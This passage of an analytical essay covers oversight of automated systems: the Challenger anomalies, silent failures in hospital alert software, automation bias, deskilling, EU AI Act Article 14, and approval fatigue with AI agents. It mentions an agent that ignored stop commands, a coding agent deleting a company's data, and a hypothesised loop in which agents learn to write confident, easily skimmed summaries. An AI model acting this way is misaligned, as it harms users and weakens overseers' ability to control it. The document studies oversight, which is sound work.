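Anyone who knows how a disaster happened can go back and find the warnings. But every working organisation tolerates many anomalies, and most of them never hurt anyone. Vaughan herself writes that the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so the ring damage did not stand out then as it does now. In a 2011 article quoted in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), the management researchers Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen reported that near misses had preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. Because they started from disasters and crises, their finding doesn't show how often near misses pass without one.

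Feynman's appendix contains a partial answer, because he also examined a part that had worked. Challenger's three main engines performed perfectly on its last flight, yet he found the same decline in their safety rules. An earlier rule, based on US aviation practice, counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure and required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA later counted only a broken blade as a failure, and allowed blades to run for as long as the earliest known crack had taken to appear. Feynman identified this drift without an engine accident to guide him. But the engines also show that drift often does no harm, at least for a while, and he conceded that treating the cracks as a maintenance problem might be correct.

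Some people objected before the Challenger accident. In 1977 a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, said it was "unacceptable" to leave the joint design unchanged. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a memo that a failure could kill people. Their warnings can't be a product of hindsight, though investigators remember them partly because they came true.

An organisation can't rely on such objections. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost with its crew of seven after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had damaged the shuttle since its first flight, and NASA treated repairing it as routine maintenance. Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, found no trail of memos from worried engineers like the one that preceded the Challenger accident.

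A screening test can be worth using even if most of the anomalies it flags are harmless. Suppose an organisation has accepted 1,000 anomalies, of which two are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it flags about 102 anomalies, of which 1.8 are dangerous, so the organisation must investigate about 56 anomalies for each dangerous one it finds. That is worthwhile if an investigation takes two engineers a month and a missed danger destroys a shuttle, but not if every investigation grounds the fleet. Nobody knows the real proportions, because organisations seldom go back and count the anomalies they accepted.

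### Tests to apply before an accident

Before the next run, an organisation can write down what result would make it stop, and it can keep its original standard beside the current one. NASA's reviewers mostly asked whether new damage was within their experience, which grew with every damaged flight. A software team might start with a rule that its agent never touches live data. Every few months, someone can compare the agent's current permissions with that rule rather than with last month's permissions.

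When an event exceeds a prediction, every approval that relied on the same reasoning should be reviewed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that the damage of April 1985 had discredited the analysis for the nozzle joint, so the similar analysis for the joints between segments should have become suspect too. The failure of one of those segment joints later destroyed Challenger.

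Comparing the conditions of abnormal runs with those of normal ones also helps. The Commission's flight records cover 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. On all four flights with joint temperatures below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, hot gas had marked a ring in a joint between segments. This happened on only three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with marked rings would have been about 1 in 250. Without the flight that launched 16 days before Challenger, the chance would have been 1 in 77.

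A search through enough variables will eventually turn up a coincidence of that size, but engineers already had a reason to suspect the cold. In bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100 degrees stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joints were at 31 degrees when Challenger launched. In Chicago, Borger explained the blown fuses in much the same way, by noticing that they coincided with the arrival of new students.

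Acceptance of an anomaly can also be set to expire, after which someone outside the project has to approve it again. After Columbia, NASA set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. Vaughan doubted that the new centre would have the authority to overturn long-settled judgments. After Challenger, NASA had created a safety office that was supposed to be independent, but the safety staff at each NASA centre still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

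## Silent failures in clinical decision support

Hospital software can fail without leaving anything to inspect, unlike the shuttle, whose engineers could measure burnt rings after a flight. Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's records or images to advise the people treating them. It may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, remind a nurse about a vaccination, mark a suspicious spot on a scan or suggest a diagnosis. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* describes its effects as generally positive, including fewer medication errors and more timely diagnoses.

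A silent failure produces no warning and leaves the output looking normal. For an alert, the normal output is usually nothing. If a reminder to test children for lead stops working, the doctor sees the same screen as for a child who has already had the test.

### Four malfunctions at one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had built its own record system. One involved amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The system was supposed to remind doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule behind the reminder.

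Reminders continued for patients already taking amiodarone because their records kept the old code. New patients did not qualify until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no effect at first. The number of reminders then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system on test patients who should have triggered the reminder. His colleagues fixed it the next day.

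The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar reminders for children of other ages had continued. The official log listed no changes to the rule since 2006, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. Somebody had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Both were blank, and the software treated blank conditions as false, so the reminder could never appear. Somebody later removed the conditions, also without recording the change.

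| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Changed drug code | 9,774 missing alerts | Over 3 years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days | Researchers' graphs, after it had ended |
| Many different reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Immediate reports from users |
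| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Fault in a separate drug database | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Early reports from users |

The failures that removed alerts lasted for years, while those that added alerts lasted for days or weeks. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the difference has an obvious explanation. A missing reminder gives a doctor nothing to report, whereas any doctor would recognise a fault when the system recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, as it did after the upgrade.

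The number of missing alerts is higher than the number of patients affected, because the same alert can appear several times during one visit. Doctors may also have ordered many of the tests without a reminder, since Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing. Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing, but not how many children went untested or came to harm.

These faults are rare, but once one begins, it can affect every patient of a certain kind. The lead reminder failed for two-year-olds about 208 times a day for 850 days. The number of alerts lost to a fault is the daily loss multiplied by the time until somebody repairs it, so halving that time saves as many alerts as halving the number of faults.

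### How hospitals find out

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for their hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had one at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 officers.

Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the officers, and 14 had noticed one while using the system themselves. Only nine had found any through ongoing tests, and six through reports on how their alerts were performing. None was totally confident that the hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

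The officers volunteered through a mailing list, so those who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. But nobody can report an undiscovered malfunction, and hospitals that rely on users' complaints will mostly discover the noisy ones. Complaints also do not always reach the right people. At the Boston hospital, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised the software developers and the staff responsible for patient safety.

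*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns at other hospitals and across record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine more cases of missing or false alerts. A common cause was that lists of drug routes included routes that do not carry the drug throughout the body.

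### Counting alerts

No single doctor sees enough alerts to notice when one disappears. A doctor who sees a particular reminder on average once a month has a 37 percent chance of going a month without it even when it is working. A hospital can count alerts across all its staff, which makes it much easier to detect when one suddenly stops firing.

One way to do this is with a control chart, which plots a count over time and marks the range that chance would normally produce. If alerts occur independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is roughly the square root of its average. An alert that averages 208 appearances a day would therefore have a standard deviation of about 14. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, any daily count from 165 to 251 would look normal, and a count of zero would be a clear warning. Real counts also vary between weekdays and weekends,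 but a chart that allowed for this could have exposed the broken lead reminder within days.

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues tested this approach on five years of data from a hospital in Portland, Oregon. A reviewer inspected graphs of 226 alerts and picked out 21 with suspicious patterns. The team confirmed four as malfunctions, found innocent explanations for eight and could not classify the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before the study.

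One such failure affected an alert that sent doctors to a special order form for enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital had attached the alert to a dummy entry in its drug list. In 2015, routine maintenance added the real entry, and doctors who chose it bypassed the alert. Monthly alerts fell from between 60 and 100 to fewer than ten. Another alert was supposed to stop patients from leaving hospital without a flu vaccination they were due. Staff switched it off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on.

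A third alert, which reminded staff to record cancer patients' heights, had stopped because the department it was written for no longer existed in the software. The fourth malfunction, in a reminder about heart patients, remains unexplained. In October 2010, somebody added to the list of drugs that should suppress the reminder. This should have reduced the number of reminders, but the number at least doubled. It later fell to just below its old level, and the pharmacy's software specialists could not explain either change.

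Control charts worked reasonably well on the 154 alerts with a stable enough history. They flagged 18 of the 19 alerts whose patterns the reviewer had found suspicious, but also 44 that the reviewer considered normal. At most four of the 62 flagged alerts were confirmed malfunctions, but 62 flags over five years is only about one a month, which a hospital could reasonably investigate. The charts' apparent sensitivity of 95 percent is less certain because the researchers measured it against one person's reading of the graphs, so a malfunction that left the graph looking normal would not have counted as a miss.

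Charts also work poorly for rare alerts. If an alert normally appears three times a year, there is a 5 percent chance of a whole year without one even if nothing is wrong. The hospital can instead open the record of an invented patient who should trigger the alert, doing deliberately what Wright did by chance. This test would also have caught the amiodarone fault, which reduced alerts gradually and was therefore harder to see on a chart than a sudden stop.

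*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts for clinical AI too. For example, a hospital could track the share of scans that an AI system marks as suspicious. A change in that share may mean the system has deteriorated or the hospital is seeing different patients. The share could also stay the same while the system marks the wrong scans, so somebody still has to compare a sample of its answers with the truth.

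### Alert fatigue

Hospital staff become less responsive to alerts when too many are irrelevant, which is known as alert fatigue. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 3.7 million alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, in the first half of 2023. Eleven of the roughly 1,500 different alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, in which staff dismiss an alert without acting on it. Staff overrode those 11 about 95 percent of the time and the rest about 75 percent.

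One of the 11 alerts prompted nurses to consider a suicide assessment. It appeared 141,431 times in six months, and nurses took no action 98 percent of the time. A review panel found that a diagnosis such as depression anywhere in the patient's list of problems could trigger the alert, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else. Nurses would have needed nearly 1,200 hours to think about each alert for half a minute. But a nurse who dismisses the alert by habit will also dismiss it for a patient in real danger, because it looks the same.

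*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can lead staff to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) described both useful and useless alerts. One often disagreed with a warning about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another would tolerate false alarms for more serious conditions.

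*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of drug interaction warnings and found that doctors and other staff overrode 79.8 percent of them, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate varied from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent. Only five of the paper's 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

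An override rate alone doesn't show whether a doctor acted on the alerts that mattered. If five alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who overrides 95 may have acted on exactly those five or on five others. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. The paper recommends looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

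Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation if people override all types of alert at similar rates. The override rates of 95 and 75 percent at the Mayo Clinic suggest that staff still distinguished between alerts to some extent, though different staff may have seen different alerts. If the problem is that staff underestimate one kind of warning, explaining the danger more clearly might help, but showing fewer alerts may not.

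Alert fatigue may also make silent failures last longer, because a doctor who dismisses a reminder 19 times out of 20 is unlikely to complain when it stops appearing.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Some failures look normal because the system gives a plausible but wrong answer. Doctors can then show automation bias, following the system's advice despite contrary evidence. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. The researchers had simulated the product, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

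| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying them. But even the very experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones.

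*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a study in which nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without an AI system's marks. Some of the marks pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. On those scans, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to protect against wrong advice, but the groups were too small to show how much.

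Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. About 70 percent of doctors in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

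| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The course did not prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course reduced it. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

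The error rates in these trials were far higher than those of a good system. The simulated mammogram product was wrong in 30 percent of the last 40 cases, and the altered ChatGPT advice was wrong in half of all cases. Researchers need frequent errors to get results from a few dozen doctors, but those results are hard to apply to a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

Experiments on monitoring reliable automation suggest that doctors might follow a rare error more readily, because they have had fewer reasons to doubt the system. Yet rare errors would do much less total harm than frequent ones. At the rates in Dratsch's study, a system with one error per 1,000 mammograms would cause inexperienced readers to make about 0.6 extra mistakes per 1,000. Even a slight improvement on the other 999 could outweigh that. The danger is greater if a system starts making the same mistake for a whole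 group of patients, as the lead reminder did, because doctors may follow it each time.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of patients' heart tracings. When the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

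### Do doctors lose skill?

To catch a machine's rare mistake, a doctor must be able to do the task unaided. Bainbridge warned that such skills fade without use, and recent studies have tested this in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor looks.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. After the introduction, the experienced doctors at these centres used AI in only some examinations. In the examinations without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly have been from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

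Loss of skill may explain the fall, but the study was observational and compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as in the patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention in examinations without AI because they had grown used to its help. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking polyps. This could become a habit and carry over to examinations without AI.

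Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers took it away, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

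The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, although the two studies counted different kinds of polyp. AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors may have lost some skill by using AI but gained some through practice, since their first and last phases were on average nearly a year and a half apart. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

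Both studies measured how well doctors work when they know the AI is off. In a silent failure, the AI is on but doesn't mark a polyp that appears on the screen. To test how well doctors catch these failures, researchers would have to count the polyps that the AI missed and the doctor found, which neither study did.

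## What makes human oversight meaningful

A hospital can put a doctor in charge of an AI system that marks polyps without ensuring that the doctor can catch a failure or do anything about it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only if four conditions hold.

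| Condition | What it requires | A case where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | Summer Yue's stop commands from her phone did nothing |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The crew of flight 72 did not know which switch would prevent a dive |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action, carry it out and keep their mind on the job | One of the Volvo test drivers was asleep |
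| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Anthropic's hired testers gained nothing by refusing a command |

A control that only seems to work, like Yue's, does not count as causal power. Self-control depends on the job as well as on the person's character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which might be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Oversight would then be ineffective, even if the person was conscientious.

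Sterz and colleagues also consider the first three conditions sufficient for moral responsibility. It is therefore a mistake to blame an operator for the failure if they lacked one of these conditions through no fault of their own.

All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues call a person effective if they are effective enough for the situation, but do not specify how much is enough. This gap is serious when failures are rare, because an operator may meet every condition on an ordinary day but not at the moment the system fails. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice from research on job design, such as making the work satisfying so that people are more likely to want to do it well.

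### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar but less orderly list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
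- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the article. Overriding and stopping require causal power, and understanding the system and its output requires epistemic access. But little in the article corresponds to fitting intentions, and it doesn't mention the system's input, which an overseer may need to see to recognise a bad result. They also think the mention of automation bias looks out of place, because it is only one of many psychological effects that weaken oversight.

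The duty concerning automation bias may also achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that it would be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In experiments, many of the Volvo drivers and the doctors in Pakistan still relied on the machine when it was wrong, even though the drivers knew that their car could not avoid obstacles and the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A company could try to satisfy the duty with a warning in the manual, but these results suggest that the warning would change little.

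Another rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps only to the extent that they catch mistakes the first misses.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The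 article covers only high-risk systems, so it would probably not cover a coding agent like the one at PocketOS.

### The case against formal approval

A sceptic can combine the research on rare failures with a political criticism of oversight rules:

1. As failures become rarer, people check less and catch a smaller share of them.
2. A checker who catches few failures adds little safety.
3. The checker still takes the blame for failures, and makes the system look safer than it is.
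4. Requiring a person to approve what a very reliable system does can therefore be worse than requiring nothing.

Experiments on monitoring and visual search mostly support the idea that people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer, but the size of the effect varies widely. Radiologists still found most of the rare cancers added to their normal work, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The radiologists knew what they were looking for and had strong reason to look for it. The share that people catch therefore depends on the conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe as well as on rarity.

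Frequent errors do not guarantee good oversight either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of London police using live facial recognition. The officers judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as they really were.

A reviewer who catches only one failure in 20 can still be worthwhile if each failure is a disaster, but reviewers can also do harm by overriding correct decisions. Suppose a system makes one error in 10,000 decisions and its reviewer catches a tenth of them, preventing one error in every 100,000 decisions. If each mistaken override causes an equally serious error, the reviewer does more harm than good unless they wrongly override fewer than about one good decision in 100,000, and hardly anyone is that careful. But if the reviewer can only pause the system, and a pause does a thousandth as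 much harm as an error, they can wrongly pause one good decision in 100 and still break even.

Much of the evidence Green reviews concerns overrides of the first kind. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green mentions one encouraging exception, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The paper itself notes that people helped by such software often decide no better than people working alone.

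Reviewers may do better if the machine passes them only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe software that produces a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right one is among them. If the set contains only one answer, it is used automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate for some tasks. But it would not help with failures that the machine doesn't flag as doubtful, as on flight 72, where the computers accepted the second spike as valid data.

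**Does the checker take the blame and lend false assurance?** In an example from Green, Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him incorrectly. The three companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called sloppy. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet police leadership had chosen to use the software, which the chief admitted was wrong 96 percent of the time.

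Green's evidence for false assurance comes largely from how institutions justify their algorithms. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public became concerned. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult software that predicts reoffending if they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the software. Green points out that the software can't improve sentencing if its scores aren't allowed to change any sentences.

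These cases show that officials use human oversight to defend algorithms, but not how often they do so or whether they would have rejected the algorithms without it. An organisation could also avoid giving false assurance by measuring and publishing how many failures its reviewers catch.

**Can approval be worse than nothing?** It can, if the reassurance does more harm than the reviewer prevents. Suppose a system with no reviewer causes 100 losses a year. A reviewer who catches 10 percent of them reduces the total to 90. But if the company feels safer and gives the system wider permissions, so that it makes 120 harmful errors a year, 108 of them get past the reviewer. In general, a reviewer who catches a share *h* of failures makes matters worse if

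increase in failures due to reassurance > *h* / (1 − *h*)

If a reviewer catches 10 percent of failures, an increase of just over 11 percent in the number of failures is enough to cancel the benefit. If the reviewer catches half, failures would have to double. The sceptical argument is therefore strong when almost nobody reads what they are approving, but weak when the reviewer is moderately good at catching failures. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra risk organisations take because a person is nominally in charge, so the argument's conclusion is a real possibility but not established.

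### What to do instead

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, and concluded that requirements for human oversight legitimise flawed algorithms while shifting accountability away from those who choose them. He proposes "institutional oversight" rather than simply removing the human reviewer. An agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would let an algorithm decide mostly alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual judgement, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

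This puts responsibility on the people with the most power over the system. But a review before deployment can't reveal a failure that nobody has thought of, and no feasible test can demonstrate an extremely low failure rate. An agency could much more easily test whether its reviewers catch errors, and Green's evidence suggests that many would fail.

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that complacency is most dangerous with systems that are good but not good enough. People stay alert when a tool is often wrong. Once a system makes far fewer errors than a skilled person, it hardly matters if people follow it without thinking, just as drivers don't supervise an automatic gearbox. Zerilli and colleagues would generally keep a system out of high-stakes decisions until it reached that level. They would also divide complex decisions into parts, so that the machine handles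 only what it does better than people and the person has real work to do.

This is a good answer to the sceptic, since a system that hardly ever fails may not need an approver. But "better than people" has to account for how bad the errors are, as well as how frequent. Suppose a person makes one $1,000 mistake in every 1,000 tasks, and a machine makes one $50,000 mistake in every 10,000. The machine errs a tenth as often, but its errors cost an average of $5 per task, compared with $1 for the person's. A system can also get worse after it has passed the threshold, as the lead-test reminder in Boston did, so somebody still has to monitor it even if nobody checks each decision.

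The central claim of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of AI agents have to pursue their own goals while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and results. They get tired of approving and stop reading closely, and they lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge warned.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train an agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve, which would make careful approval even rarer.

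One proposal is for developers to give overseers' needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. Software could ask users to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that users can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval.

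The claim about degradation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Some of that evidence comes from users' own accounts and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which differs from supervising an agent. Studies of colonoscopy also disagree about whether doctors lose skill. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger, and several of the remedies would make sense even without a lasting loss of skill. However, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies have drawbacks, since users may dislike software that makes them think harder, and monitoring how well people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance.

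Some developers have responded to approval fatigue by asking for fewer approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users could already avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that is safe but takes a lot of work to maintain, or by switching off all permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations. The company therefore built its automated check, which is now the default for many customers but, according to Hyrax, remains optional for large businesses on the Enterprise plan. In an earlier study, quoted by jc-aiwiki, Anthropic described effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters."

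*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has useful terms for this change. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when necessary, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. The paper calls approving every action an agent takes on a long task "impossible by construction", which is too strong, since many Claude Code users did approve individual actions, though often badly. More importantly, it warns that a person on the loop needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, because a capable agent does many unusual but harmless things.

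Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted the automated check submitted about 25 percent more code changes. That doesn't make the approach wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for matters that need no human judgement. They disagree about what the person does afterwards. A user who no longer approves commands is less tired, but also has less reason to follow what the agent is doing. If something strange happens after three uneventful hours, the user may be free to intervene but not know where to start.

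### Containing a failure without explaining it

The crew of flight 72 did not know how to prevent the dives, but they did know how to limit the harm, so their oversight was effective against only part of the danger.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person can oversee a system effectively without knowing everything about a situation, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. In their example, someone sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as effective oversight, whether or not the person knows why the robot moved. By the same standard, the first Lion Air crew exercised effective oversight when they cut the power to the stabiliser motor without knowing what was driving it.

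An operator can therefore handle an unexplained failure if they can see the harm and have the means and time to stop it. These conditions are hard to meet. The PocketOS deletion probably happened too fast for even an expert watching every command to stop it, so only limits set in advance would have contained it.

To notice harm, people often need to understand the task more than the machine. A radiologist using an AI system to analyse mammograms needs to be able to read a mammogram, but doesn't need to know how the system analyses them. Explanations of the machine's reasoning have been less helpful. Green cites studies in which they did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, and some in which they made people trust wrong predictions more.

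Someone also has to know which state is safe. Flying by hand is usually the safe state, but on the 737 MAX it was not. The operator can learn this from a procedure that other people have worked out, as the Qantas crew did in December 2008. Those people do not always need to know the full cause of the failure either, as Airbus's fix after Qantas flight 72 showed.

People most need to understand a failure when they have to decide whether to use the system again. A crew can contain a fault and land without knowing its cause, but engineers then have to judge whether the aircraft is fit for the next crew. After the first Lion Air flight, they judged wrongly. If nobody can explain a failure, the safest course is to keep in place whatever contained it.

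Article 14 requires a stop that leads to a safe state, which fits this view well because the operator can use it without explaining anything. A button can be enough for a program that drafts letters, but for an aircraft in flight or an agent halfway through moving a company's database, simply stopping may be the most dangerous choice. The designers of such systems therefore have to create a safe state before the operator needs one.

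## Monitoring methods for very rare failures

If an AI agent takes one bad action in 10,000, a person who reviews 100 actions a day will see a bad one about once every 100 working days. That is two or three a year, too few to tell how reliably the reviewer catches them. If there are two in a year, a reviewer who catches half of all bad actions has a one-in-four chance of catching both. Collecting 50 bad actions, enough for a rough estimate of the share the reviewer catches, would take 20 years, and someone would also have to find the ones the reviewer missed.

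Some monitoring methods compensate for the rarity of failures by giving people more of them to find. Others reduce how much people have to look at, or limit the damage a missed failure can do.

### Seeded failures

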